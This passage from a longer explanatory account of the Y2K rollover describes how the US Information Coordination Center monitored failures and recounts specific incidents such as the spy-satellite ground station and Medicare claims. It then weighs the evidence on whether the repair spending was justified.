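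Coordinators set different thresholds for what to report. Japan required institutions in even its remotest regions to report any glitch that might be related to Y2K. When its coordinator asked what other countries did, McConnell replied that most might have collected reports only of serious problems, according to the minutes in *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2000). A country with no incidents on the website was therefore not necessarily concealing any, since it may not have asked about small ones.

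## Watching the rollover and handling failures as they came

The US government also had to decide which failures it wanted reported, and it needed somewhere to receive the reports. About 15 federal emergency operations centres already existed, but Koskinen said none of them could gather information from every level of government, private industry and foreign countries (Dorobek, 1999, *On New Year's Eve, he'll be at the epicenter of Y2K action*). Unlike a hurricane, the date fault could affect every region on the same night.

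### The Information Coordination Center

President Clinton created the ICC on 14 June 1999 by Executive Order 13127, *Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (Clinton, 1999). The order directed it to help government and industry share information, coordinate agencies' assessments of Y2K emergencies and, if necessary, help restore failed systems. Koskinen chose Peter Kind, a retired general who had run information systems for the Army, as its director. Kind had less than six months before the rollover to obtain a budget, recruit staff and set up the reporting system.

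Senators Fred Thompson and Robert Bennett thought this was too late. They wrote to Clinton in May to ask what the centre was doing, and Thompson complained that the administration had waited "until the 11th hour", according to Government Executive's *Senators say Y2K crisis center is moving too slowly* (1999). In July, Bennett questioned spending $40 million to $50 million on a centre that would operate so briefly. Koskinen replied that the work would help officials handle future cyberattacks, Government Executive's *Feds draw lessons for computer security from Y2K* (1999) reported.

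Organisations reported to the ICC through a database called the Information Collection and Reporting System (ICRS), giving themselves one of three colours:

- Green: operations were normal.
- Yellow: an incident had reduced capacity or service.
- Red: an incident had reduced capacity significantly.

They reported twice a day from 28 December to 7 January, and whenever their status changed significantly. The ICC presumed a sector was green unless someone reported an incident serious enough to change its colour. Koskinen pointed out that "normal" could not mean free of faults, because large organisations always have some computer trouble. If staff repaired a fault before it reduced service, the colour stayed green, so the ICC could see whether services were running but did not get a full count of date errors. Kind encouraged organisations to describe minor faults in a remarks field, and he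 told GAO that some wrote a great deal while others left it empty.

Local governments sent reports through their states to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters. About 750 localities in 37 states and territories filed their own reports. If a state sent nothing, staff at one of FEMA's ten regional centres contacted it. The Department of Defense reported over a secure line, and the State Department passed on its embassies' assessments. The ICC also drew on the IY2KCC's Global Status Watch.

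For private industry, the ICC relied on 11 National Information Centers, nearly all of them run by trade associations. They covered airlines, electricity, finance, natural gas, oil, pharmaceuticals, retail, telecommunications and computer security. NERC, for example, reported on individual electricity organisations and, like the oil and gas associations, had representatives in the Department of Energy's emergency centre. The ICC needed to build few new relationships because many of these associations had been surveying their members for the Council since 1998.

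The ICC had about 30 staff in late 1999 and grew to between 175 and 200 for the rollover. Route Fifty's *Center will monitor global Y2K status* (1999) described a glass-walled room for Koskinen, Kind and other senior officials, surrounded by desks for each sector. Officials on loan from the agencies worked at these desks, reading incoming reports, telephoning their agencies and following the news. This let them disprove rumours as well as confirm failures. When a website reported that a hospital's dispensing system had failed, a health official at the ICC asked the Food and Drug Administration to investigate, and the agency found the report false.

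In early tests of the reporting system, some information went to the wrong places, and agency officials found that filing a report took longer than they had expected. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted further problems in the December exercise, weeks before the rollover. The committee still concluded that the ICC had accomplished its mission, and GAO, which observed the centre at work, found that reporting generally went as planned.

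### Who would have decided in a crisis

The ICC's staff would analyse reports and send them to the agencies responsible for any response, according to Nextgov's *Center gives global view of Y2K problems* (1999). The Senate committee said the ICC was "expressly not intended to serve as a decision-making body". Clinton's order left agencies' existing emergency powers in place and asked the ICC to help coordinate their efforts to restore critical systems.

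The power to act therefore stayed where it had been. A company would repair its own equipment, and local officials would deal with the effects on residents. If they needed more help, the state would provide it or ask for federal assistance. FEMA would coordinate that assistance under the Federal Response Plan, the government's standing disaster plan. Lacy Suiter, who ran FEMA's response operations, told the EIIP Virtual Forum (2000), an online discussion for emergency managers, that "local governments own disasters" and that FEMA supplements their work. Military commanders remained responsible for their own forces.

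Under this arrangement, no one had to learn a new chain of command on New Year's Eve. It would have worked less well if two sectors had needed the same scarce engineers or generators, because the agency leading one sector had no authority over the agency leading another. Koskinen could have taken such a dispute to the President, but the ICC could not have settled it. The Senate committee thought that having many high-ranking officials at the ICC would have sped up communication in a crisis. Those officials could at least have negotiated in person.

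### People and equipment on standby

FEMA assigned about 800 employees to the rollover. They worked at its headquarters, its regional centres, the ICC and an emergency site at Mount Weather, or served as liaisons with the states. All 50 states and five territories opened their emergency operations centres from 28 December to 4 January. According to the Senate committee, this was the first time emergency managers in every state had been on duty at once in anticipation of a single hazard. FEMA also gave office space to a team that would coordinate aid between states.

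Telephone failures could have cut these centres off from one another, so the government prepared other ways to communicate. Emergency telecommunications teams worked shifts of eight to 12 hours, according to the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000). There were also 312 radio stations ready to carry emergency messages. Organisations that could not reach the ICC's database over the internet could report by fax, mobile phone or dedicated line, with FEMA's emergency network as a last resort.

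Companies put extra technicians on site, and some switched to manual operation before midnight so that a faulty controller could not stop the service. The Senate committee believed these precautions prevented further failures. Manual operation could be hard work. Kazakhstan reported that staff at a power station with unrepaired systems had 250 devices to control at each generating unit.

Because 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, many offices were closed, and their staff had two days to test systems before customers needed them. GAO called this use of the weekend a key reason why errors had so little effect. At the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge site, for example, staff tested a nuclear-material tracking system that normally did not run at weekends. One part of the software had begun naming files with four-digit years, while the part that transferred the files was still set up for two-digit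 years. Staff moved the files on magnetic tape, as their contingency plan provided, and soon corrected the fault.

### The satellite ground station

The most serious American failure that night came at 7 p.m. in Washington, when the many military systems that keep Greenwich Mean Time reached 2000. A computer failed at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites, according to the New York Times article *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000). The satellites kept working and sending data, but the station could not process it.

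Briefings by the Department of Defense on 4 and 13 January give this approximate timeline:

- 7 p.m.: Staff notice the failure, and by 7.30 they are sure it is a real fault.
- 9.30 p.m.: They report it to senior commanders. Meanwhile, the admiral in charge of Y2K monitoring, who has not yet heard, tells reporters that there have been no problems.
- 10.45 p.m.: Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, learns of the failure.
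- 11.45 p.m.: A backup procedure is working.
- Sunday 2 January, late afternoon: The normal system is fully restored.

Hamre said on 1 January that the station had been unable to process data for two to three hours. If the backup started only shortly before 11.45, the outage lasted closer to five hours.

The Y2K repair itself had caused the failure. Engineers could not test the whole repair without stopping a system that ran continuously, so they tested it in sections. Each section worked alone, but two of them did not work together, an error that an end-to-end test would probably have caught. A reporter asked why the Pentagon had not planned a short shutdown for a full test, since it also said that other intelligence systems could cover the loss. The Pentagon's spokesman answered that officials had expected the repair to work and preferred to keep the system running.

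The recovery went much better than the testing. Staff had planned and rehearsed a manual procedure, which at first restored about half of the system's normal capacity. With practice, they raised this to about 90% over the next two days. The Pentagon acknowledged losing some data permanently but said it had met all its high-priority needs. Outsiders could not check that claim because the system was secret. The satellites that warn of missile launches were unaffected.

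Y2K monitoring also brought the problem to senior officials' attention sooner. The Pentagon's spokesman said staff would normally have reported such a fault the next day, in a routine summary. Department of Defense officials said the failure was also reported directly to the ICC. The public found out later. Hamre said he would not have told reporters that a reconnaissance system was down until he knew there was a fix, because an enemy might have taken advantage. CBS News' *Blind Eyes In The Sky* noted that officials had repeatedly assured the public that night that Y2K had not affected US defence systems.

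### The wind-shear alarms

The FAA's wind-shear alert system, which warns of sudden changes in wind near airports, also failed at midnight Greenwich time. It displayed an error and stopped working at eight sites: Atlanta, Chicago, Denver, New Orleans, Orlando, St Louis, Tampa and New York's LaGuardia. The FAA had no backup for it.

Field staff restarted the equipment. One site was back in five minutes, and the slowest took two hours and 12 minutes. The failure did not affect flights, but GAO said it could have in severe weather.

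This was a small-scale common-mode failure, in which the same system stopped in eight cities at once. A restart was enough to fix it, but the FAA needed someone at every site who could do one. A single expert travelling between the cities would have taken days.

A second weather system failed ten minutes later. It began sending data dated 2010, rejected information from the National Weather Service and stopped properly updating 13 stations that brief pilots. The contractor that maintained it reloaded the software within ten minutes, and everything was back to normal in about two hours.

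### The misdated Medicare claims

The Medicare failure developed more slowly and began outside the government. Hospitals, doctors and other providers sent their claims to contractors, which processed them for the Health Care Financing Administration. After the rollover, the contractors began receiving claims for treatment dated 1900 or 2099. The agency traced most of them to providers that had not upgraded their systems.

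One contractor received about 11,000 misdated claims in the first two weeks of January and corrected the dates electronically. The agency told the contractor to stop because it did not want anyone to alter a claim without the provider's agreement. It instructed the data centres to return misdated claims instead, and contractors advised the providers to update their software. This was slower than correcting the dates centrally, but it kept the records accurate and gave providers a reason to fix the fault.

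GAO reported that by mid-February, 45 contractors had received at least 50,475 misdated claims from 872 submitters. Medicare had repaired its own systems but could not prevent these errors, because the faulty software belonged to hundreds of separate organisations. The contractors could only stop the bad dates from going further and wait for each provider to act.

On 3 January the agency learned of a separate fault that prevented a bank from receiving electronic transactions from six Medicare contractors. The contractors sent the data on diskettes by overnight mail until the bank repaired its software on 6 January. As a result, at least $50 million in payments to hospitals and other providers arrived a day late.

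### Smaller failures

Most of the other failures organisations reported were minor. The table gives a selection from GAO's testimony, the Senate committee's final report and the EIIP discussion. The Senate committee warned that it could not verify each incident on its list or confirm that the date fault was responsible.

| System | What went wrong | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card payments | More than 7,000 small merchants had not upgraded their software, which produced over 470,000 duplicate charges | Card companies refused to settle these merchants' payments until they upgraded |
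| Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago | A faulty link held up about $700,000 in tax payments from 68 banks | Staff fixed it overnight |
| Unemployment claims in Florida and Kentucky | Telephone systems rejected claims from fewer than 150 people | Claimants posted paper forms |
| Navajo Nation police dispatch | Seven of eight servers failed | Dispatchers worked by hand until technicians had fixed all of them by 19 January |
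| British card readers | About 5% of banks' terminals failed before New Year because they looked four days ahead | Banks and retailers had largely solved the problem by 30 December |
| Delaware slot machines | About 800 shut down after reading the year as 1900 | |
| FEMA's staffing system | It could send reservists out in 1999 but could not recall them in 2000 | FEMA fixed it |

Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) listed similar faults abroad, including payment system trouble at Denmark's second-largest bank and wrong dates on older cash registers across Greece. France found minor problems at ground stations for a military satellite system.

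### What the night tested

The rollover showed that people already at their posts could repair scattered faults quickly. The satellite station's staff were sure of their problem within half an hour and had rehearsed a substitute. The FAA had staff who could restart its alarms. Recovery took longest at small organisations that had no technicians waiting. The vendor of the credit card software said it had told users about the upgrade in February 1999, but more than 1,000 of the 7,000 merchants had still not fixed their systems by 19 January 2000.

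The ICC faced a much easier test. The people who ran each system, or their contractors, did the repairs, and no failure was severe enough to make sectors compete for help. The centre showed that it could collect reports from across the country and check rumours, but it never had to support a decision about which service to restore first.

The centre might also have struggled to collect reports in a real disaster. Suiter said that simultaneous reports from all 50 states would have jammed ICRS, and that FEMA had never tested it at that load. He thought this unlikely and expected state and regional officials to handle most problems before they reached Washington. His view was reasonable for ordinary disasters, but the centre was built to deal with a shared fault, which was also the most likely cause of 50 reports at once.

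The standby effort had a similar weakness. States can lend one another emergency crews only if some of them have crews to spare. Faxes and mobile phones would have been little use in a widespread telephone failure, so FEMA's network and the radio stations would have had to carry the traffic. The telephones kept working, so they did not have to.

The ICC ended full operations on 7 January and planned to resume them for the leap day. On 29 February, Louisiana's system for checking Medicaid eligibility did not accept the date and was interrupted for about ten hours, though eligibility could be checked in other ways. By then the government was already planning to dismantle the $50 million centre and give its equipment to FEMA, according to Dorobek (2000), *Security advocates find it tough to ride Y2K coattails*.

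## Judging the result: was a disaster averted or the danger overstated?

On 27 January 2000, two House subcommittees held a joint hearing whose title included the question "did the world overreact, and what did we learn?" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Year 2000 computer problem*, 2000). "Was that money well spent? Of course it was," said Representative Horn, who had graded the agencies' progress (Government Executive, *House bids adieu to the Y2K problem*, 2000). He argued that private companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would not have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000). Sceptics replied that countries and firms that had spent very little came through just as well.

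The two sides were often arguing about different questions. One was whether serious failures would have followed without repairs, and the other was whether the repairs were worth paying for in advance. A repair can prevent a real failure and still cost more than the failure would have.

### What the tests found

Tests are the best evidence that the fault was dangerous, because they show directly what an unrepaired system would have done. Thomas lists several that failed:

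- The British Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired, because of a fault in the field equipment that activates it.
- In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000. They could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.
- The US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose steering control and disabled their fire detection.
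- BP Exploration found an error on its oil platforms that it said justified the cost of its whole Y2K programme.
- About 10% of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

In the Office of International Information Programs' interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen said that Los Angeles County had checked thousands of systems and estimated that about 60% of them would have stopped.

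These examples prove that some important systems had the fault, but not how common such systems were, because people remember and talk about the tests that failed. A failed test also does not show how much harm would have followed. The Swedish reactor's shutdown would have reduced the utility's electricity output, which is far less serious than an accident.

The food company Kraft recorded its successful tests as well. It tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. Three of those 83, or about 4%, had a problem with the year 2000. They made up only 0.4% of all the controllers tested, but Kraft could not ignore them, because if a controller failed and staff could not tell whether food had cooked properly, they had to destroy the food.

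The case that the danger was real is strongest for large financial systems, and part of it comes from a sceptic, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. In 1986 he handled communications security for a bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His manager warned that 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before 2000, followed by 90-day deposits and finally current accounts. The bank's leaders rejected the warning, and the bank later spent a fortune on the repair. The problem followed from how the program did its arithmetic, so no forecast was needed to see it.

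Koskinen went further, saying that if everyone had stopped work two years before the rollover, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and "the world as we knew it would end". Nobody can test that claim, but there is good evidence that without repairs, many banks, payroll systems and benefit agencies would have miscalculated or stopped. The evidence for long power cuts or a general collapse is much weaker.

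### Anderson's survey of Cambridge University

Three weeks before the rollover, Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* on the systems at his university, where he taught software engineering and sat on the Y2K committee. Its more than a hundred departments and about thirty colleges between them treated patients, ran particle accelerators, housed students and flew aircraft. Anderson thought this mixture could stand in for a broad range of small and medium-sized businesses.

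He had been fairly worried at first. In July 1998 he gave colleagues these rough odds for Britain:

- 5% for serious national disruption, such as a power failure lasting more than 48 hours
- 15% for lesser disruption, such as the failure of some local utilities
- 60% for disruption caused indirectly by business failures overseas
- 20% for no measurable economic damage

The departments then listed and checked their systems, and most were fine. Many of the faulty ones, mainly personal computers, only needed their date reset in January. Others would record a wrong date that did not matter to their users. The university had to replace some equipment, including alarms, door-entry systems and laboratory counters, but Anderson found none whose failure would have been catastrophic. For example, if an electronic door lock failed, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour.

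He concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, and that doing nothing was probably rational for a small business owner. He also found departments using Y2K to get new equipment. Some wanted to replace the same computer models that others planned to keep and reset by hand, and one asked for a new microwave oven.

The survey is good evidence about small organisations, but when Anderson imagined the university "doing nothing", he assumed its suppliers would still do their work. Some expensive equipment, such as the university's scanners, would have failed without software patches, which the manufacturers delivered in time. He also remained worried about large companies, and wrote that the collapse of a big-name firm, possibly a bank, would not surprise him.

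### The countries and firms that did little

Before the rollover, Anderson noticed that BT and Unilever were each spending at least £100 million on repairs while similar companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing. Both groups used much the same equipment, so "they could not both be right".

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that the rollover had shown the danger to be overstated. He pointed to Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999. The body's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italian organisations repaired only critical systems, and in November 1999 Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid the country around New Year. Yet Italy had no serious failures, and neither did the countries of Eastern Europe, which Quiggin said had almost entirely ignored the problem.

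Small firms seemed to show the same thing. *Countdown to Year 2000 What You See Is What You Get* (Reid, 1999) cited the survey in which more than 40% of 14 million small American businesses planned no action. CBS News reported that President Clinton was still concerned late in 1999 about some small businesses, schools, hospitals and developing countries. None of these groups suffered widespread failures in January.

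If the fault was as dangerous as governments had said, organisations that did little to fix it should have suffered visibly more than those that did a lot. They did not, and defenders of the repairs gave several reasons why.

Some countries depended less on computers. Koskinen said that power and telephone systems in most developing countries still used analogue devices, which had gauges rather than digital readouts and did not process dates. This explains a good deal about very poor countries, but Quiggin called the explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He added that less advanced countries should have had more trouble if they still relied on old mainframes and programs from the 1970s.

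Late starters also had an easier job. The cost of repairing a line of business software had fallen from dollars to cents, and early starters had already found out which equipment was safe. Heathrow told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed, and in 1997 many people thought lifts were at risk. Koskinen said engineers found after about a year of testing that lifts did not have the problem. A country that started in 1999 did not need to repeat those tests.

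Quiggin replied that if Italy could safely wait for others to do the testing, Australia could have waited too. He was probably right about lifts and office equipment. But not everyone could wait, because somebody had to do the tests. Large organisations also needed years to repair their own programs, however much they learned from others. US federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still busy in mid-1999.

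Other people's repairs protected some organisations that made none themselves. Multinational companies worked on their plants abroad and pressed local suppliers to prepare, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Software makers also released their patches worldwide, according to a later defence of the repair effort in The Conversation. A shop in Naples could thus benefit from a repair that an American bank had demanded. Quiggin objected that this did not fit the official story, in which every organisation had to check vast numbers of devices. His objection counts against the advice to check every device, but a supplier's patch could still have prevented a real failure.

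Many countries and organisations set their clocks back. The Senate committee said most repairs outside the United States were of this kind but gave no count. Where that is true, the computers' clocks had not reached 2000, so a quiet January does not show that the fault was harmless. The cheap temporary measure was still enough to keep services running there, which supports Quiggin's argument about cost.

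Finally, organisations did not report everything. The Council's final report, which Quiggin quotes, said that over 70% of surveyed companies had experienced Y2K glitches before the rollover, while the public knew of virtually none. Under-reporting can hide many billing errors but not a national power cut or a week without banking, so it does not explain why the worst predictions failed.

Quiggin's comparison is therefore persuasive evidence that limited and late repairs were enough in many places. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened without any repairs, because every country with many computers could draw on work done elsewhere.

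### What the spending index can show

The International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to answer the critics by adjusting each country's spending for the number of computer systems it had. Nobody had reliable counts of those systems, so the centre used telephone lines as a substitute:

Y2K spending index = a country's Y2K spending in 1999 ÷ its number of telephone lines

The spending figures came from the research firm International Data Corporation and covered 50 countries. The index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Thomas reproduces three of the calculations:

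| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

The index is most useful for Italy. Italy spent $2.5 billion in one year, so it cannot serve as an example of a country that made no repairs. It spent about half as much per line as the United States and had no obviously worse result.

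Quiggin thought English-speaking countries had overreacted partly because their managers feared lawsuits. Sweden's place at the top does not fit this explanation well, since Sweden has a different legal tradition yet spent more per line than the United States did.

But the index cannot show whether any country spent the right amount. The centre argued that countries more dependent on computers spent proportionately more, and that late starters paid less for the same work. Both claims are plausible, but the index would show heavy spending by computerised countries whether they needed the repairs or were overcautious. Telephone lines are also a poor measure of computing, since a household and a bank's data centre might each have one. Programmers' wages also differed between countries.

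Another weakness is that the index covers only 1999. International Data Corporation estimated that American organisations spent $114 billion between 1995 and 2001, only about a quarter of it in 1999. Over the whole period the American figure would be more than $600 per line. Late starters did most of their work in 1999, so the index probably understates the gap between early and late starters.

### How the estimates changed before the rollover

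In the late 1990s nobody knew how many embedded systems would fail. A British government report that Thomas cites estimated that around 7 billion were in use in 1996. Research the following year found that about 5% of them failed Y2K tests, as did 50% to 80% of the more sophisticated ones. According to the Senate committee, experts in late 1998 and early 1999 projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%.

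The estimated failure rate fell enormously after 1997. Out of 7 billion chips, a rate of 2% means 140 million failures, and a rate of 0.001% means 70,000. Some of the fall may not reflect better knowledge, because the early studies counted whole systems and the later figures counted chips, and a system with dozens of chips can fail because of one.

Engineers had learned that most chips did not use the date. Koskinen gave the example of runway lights. The chips in the lights did not need the year, but they sent information to a computer that controlled the lights' cycle, and that computer did. Once engineers understood this, they could check one control system instead of hundreds of lights. Quiggin thought the danger had always been implausible, because a device that relied on the right date would fail whenever someone changed its battery, so a sensible designer would avoid making one.

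The better estimate of chip failures came too late to save much money. American organisations had spent about 70% of their Y2K money by the end of 1998, according to International Data Corporation, when experts still expected 2% or 3% of chips to fail.

Quiggin argued that there was a clue in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year and their software was already handling dates in 2000. Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of 2000, or a little under twice as many in 2000 as in 1999. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so Quiggin concluded from this ratio that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero critical failures, even if nobody made any more repairs.

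His forecast was right, but the reasoning has gaps. Seeing no failures does not prove that there was no risk. If failures were independent and one critical failure was expected in 1999, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none, and about two would be expected in 2000. The early failures also differed in kind from those expected at midnight. Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a study for the US Commerce Department, explained that programs that fail early often do forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can manage without for a while. Equipment that used the current date would not fail until midnight. Organisations also kept making repairs, spending $28.9 billion in the United States in 1999 alone.

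Even so, a quiet year should have made governments less worried, and at least one finance ministry, the Australian Treasury, had reached a similar view by March 1999. In cabinet papers described by the Canberra Times, Australia's foreign affairs department cited estimates that up to half of the world's companies and governments would suffer a mission-critical failure, at a total cost of up to $3.2 trillion. The Treasury called the department's submission "overly pessimistic" and expected a small economic effect, because firms knew the date and could arrange alternatives.

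### What the repairs cost

No one knows what the world spent. The estimates differ in what they cover as well as in size:

| Coverage | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $100 billion | Brown and Campbell |
| United States | $114 billion or $134 billion, in separate estimates | International Data Corporation |
| United States | $150 billion to $225 billion | Gartner |
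| World, private organisations only | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| World | About $200 billion | Koskinen |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
| World | $300 billion to $500 billion | Thomas |
| World | $500 billion | A Newsweek journalist |

Brown and Campbell were confident only that the American total was at least $50 billion and unlikely to exceed $150 billion. They drew partly on work by Federal Reserve analysts, who had used companies' reports to investors and thought their estimate might be too low. International Data Corporation had surveyed about 2,200 organisations. Koskinen reached his world figure by assuming the United States accounted for about half the total. He called the early forecasts of $300 billion to $600 billion "pretty much guesses". Thomas said his own range was "not well evidenced".

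Australia's official estimate of its Y2K spending was A$12 billion, including the A$544 million the federal government spent on its own programme. Quiggin suspected that the national total was too high, since the government was a large part of the economy and had worked more systematically than most.

These figures overstate what Y2K alone cost, because many organisations bought new systems they would have needed soon anyway. Koskinen thought federal agencies had taken the chance to replace old systems in 20% to 25% of cases. If a company bought a $1 million system two years early, only the cost of paying two years sooner was due to Y2K. Organisations also gained inventories of their systems and better knowledge of their suppliers.

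The money spent on Y2K remediation had other uses. Brown and Campbell pointed out that the American economy was close to full employment, so a programmer who was checking dates could not be writing new software.

### The case for fixing on failure

Quiggin proposed repairing most systems only when they failed, an approach known as "fix on failure", with exceptions for a few mission-critical systems. Organisations already handled most software errors this way. They expected computers to go wrong, and designers made dangerous equipment fail safely. For example, the barriers at a level crossing drop if the power goes off.

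Waiting to repair systems until they fail can save a great deal of money, because finding faults and testing were the expensive parts of Y2K work. An owner who waits pays only for the systems that fail, and the failure shows where to look, whereas repairing in advance means examining every system, including those without the fault. Brown and Campbell cited a survey in which about 10% of businesses were taking this approach to equipment with embedded chips.

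Anderson had another reason to think firms could cope. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies that sold backup computers had claimed the average firm could not survive long without its machines. An IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in the early 1990s destroyed the systems of hundreds of London firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days, but Anderson found no report of a firm going out of business.

Whether to check in advance depends on the chance of failure and the damage it would do. Brown and Campbell described the rule that a firm would follow if it considered only its own interests:

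Check if the cost of checking < the probability of failure × the loss from failure

Suppose checking a device costs $100 and a failure would cost its owner $10,000. The owner has to pay to repair a faulty device either way, so that cost can be left out.

| Chance of failure | Expected loss without a check | Cost of the check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $250 | $100 | Yes |
| 1% | $100 | $100 | Breaks even |
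| 0.001% | $0.10 | $100 | No |

An owner who believed the estimates of early 1999 was right to check, but given the later figure, checking would have made sense only if a failure could cost more than $10 million. At Kraft's rate of about 0.4%, checking pays if a failure would cost more than $25,000, and a stopped production line might well cost more than that.

Sharing results also lowers the cost of checking for each owner. If 1,000 owners have identical devices and one of them publishes a test, the cost is ten cents each. Companies did share some results, but Anderson described British hospitals and research institutes all writing to the same suppliers and getting the same evasive answers. He blamed the lack of collective action, particularly by the government's Medical Devices Agency, which had refused to set up a general clearing house because it could not verify the information. At least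 some of the waste therefore came from duplicated checks rather than from the decision to check.

### When many systems fail at once

The example assumes that each owner can get a repair promptly, which may not be true in a common-mode failure. Brown and Campbell warned that many simultaneous failures could "overwhelm the capacity for fixes", and by November 1999 many devices already had long waiting lists.

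Suppose 250 of 10,000 devices (2.5%) fail on the same morning. Each failure costs $10,000 a day, and a technician can repair one device a day. With 250 technicians, every device is working by the end of the first day and the total loss is $2.5 million. With only 25 technicians, the repairs take ten days, the average wait is 5.5 days, and the total loss rises to $13.75 million. Checking all the devices in advance would have cost $1 million.

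The shortage also makes checking worthwhile at a lower failure rate, because it makes common faults much more expensive. With 25 technicians, the break-even point falls from 1% to about 0.6%. At a failure rate of 0.001%, however, the expected number of failures among the 10,000 devices is only 0.1, so a queue is unlikely to form and the shortage does not justify checking every device.

Queues also explain why owners might make too few repairs if left to themselves. When 250 devices are waiting, an owner whose device fails loses $55,000 on average. Preventing that failure also shortens the queue for others, which brings the total saving to $100,000. The owner has no financial reason to count the $45,000 that others save. This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision maker. Brown and Campbell thought it justified public pressure on firms to make repairs.

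Fixing systems only after they fail is also a poor choice where harm is permanent or nobody notices the error. The British laboratory system that miscalculated pregnant women's ages kept producing results, so there was no visible failure to prompt a repair. Some repairs also take too long. A bank that discovered in January that it had to correct millions of lines of code could not have stayed closed until the work was done.

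In a comment on Quiggin's later article, a programmer who had worked on laboratory systems argued that a two-day failure does much more damage in a laboratory than in an office's accounts. Blood samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so the laboratory faces a backlog as well as a repair.

The money spent on large financial systems, benefit payment systems and safety equipment was therefore probably worthwhile, even in hindsight. Searching for faults in ordinary chips was reasonable at first but turned out to be mostly unnecessary. Small firms with simple systems were usually better off waiting, as long as their suppliers provided patches. Nobody has measured how much of the total spending went to each of these groups, so there is no reliable figure for the waste.

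### Why managers preferred to spend

Horn's argument that boards would not have allowed waste assumes that boards face equal penalties for spending too much and too little. Quiggin thought the penalties were unequal. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money, but could lose their job or be sued if something failed. A manager could safely check everything, because the absence of failures would look like success.

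Koskinen described almost the same incentive when he defended the spending. He said that if a company had a major failure in January, no one would accept the answer "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

Auditors and suppliers added to the pressure. By 1997, Thomas says, most audit firms had told clients to get their critical systems certified so that the auditors could approve the accounts. Some suppliers then refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so customers had to buy replacements.

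Competition limited this kind of overspending in some industries. Brown and Campbell explained that a firm with many rivals could not easily pass the cost on to customers, so it had a reason to accept some risk. A regulated monopoly could often raise its prices to cover repairs, and its managers would be in trouble if the service failed, so it had "large incentives to fix everything". Horn's proof is fairly good for a manufacturer with tight margins and weaker for an electricity company.

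### What each side has conceded

The people who led the repairs no longer defend the more extreme claims about the danger. Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated it somewhat to sell their services, and that others did so to draw attention to a real problem. He also says systems were less tightly connected than experts had feared. Koskinen agreed that many smaller organisations had made late, ad hoc repairs and "gotten through it well". He said "we got lucky" that so few chips could stop an operation by themselves. But he knew of no bank, power company or telephone company that thought it could have done as well with half the money.

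Quiggin has conceded less, though more than his reputation as a sceptic might suggest. In 2004 he wrote that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, but accepted that the repairs had prevented some relatively minor problems and that a few mission-critical systems needed work in advance. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the date change, he acknowledged that programmers in large organisations had put in a huge effort and fixed plenty of bugs. In replies to readers, he called the work a success for organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, and agreed that fixing systems such as GPS had been important.

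Quiggin still thinks the same approach wasted other people's time and money. He had sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no date-critical systems, yet the official advice included checking its microwave ovens. When a reader mentioned errors in capital gains tax, he answered that such calculations go wrong all the time and organisations mostly correct them afterwards.

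Quiggin also wrote that the American government's final report had concluded that fixing on failure was right for small businesses. That goes further than the passage he quoted in 2004, in which the Council said only that most Y2K problems could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone, and that it had too little information to know how many small firms had trouble. Quiggin drew the conclusion about fixing on failure himself, though it was reasonable.

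The two sides now agree that banks had to repair their ledgers and that testing microwave ovens was unnecessary. They still disagree about the many systems in between, such as a large company's tax, billing and stock programs, where errors would have been troublesome but not disastrous.

### Why nobody made a full evaluation

Evidence collected in 2000 could have narrowed that disagreement, because organisations still had their test results and the staff who had done the work. But the bodies that might have collected it were closing. The Senate committee published its final report on 29 February 2000 and disbanded the same day. The IY2KCC was due to close on 1 March, and the Council closed at the end of that month.

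The official accounts came from people who had led or supported the effort. Australia's was 17 pages and, according to Quiggin, did not compare costs with benefits. The Council's ran to about 30 pages, mostly about its own activities. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary because evidence in 1998 and early 1999 had pointed to a serious threat. That is a fair defence of the decision to start, but it does not show which repairs were worth their cost. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives considered a resolution praising the federal workforce.

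Quiggin thought there was little demand for a more critical assessment. Almost everyone in government had supported the policy, so no party or department stood to gain from finding that it had cost too much. He suggested that governments should routinely evaluate preventive programmes and appoint someone to argue against a policy when everyone else agrees on it.

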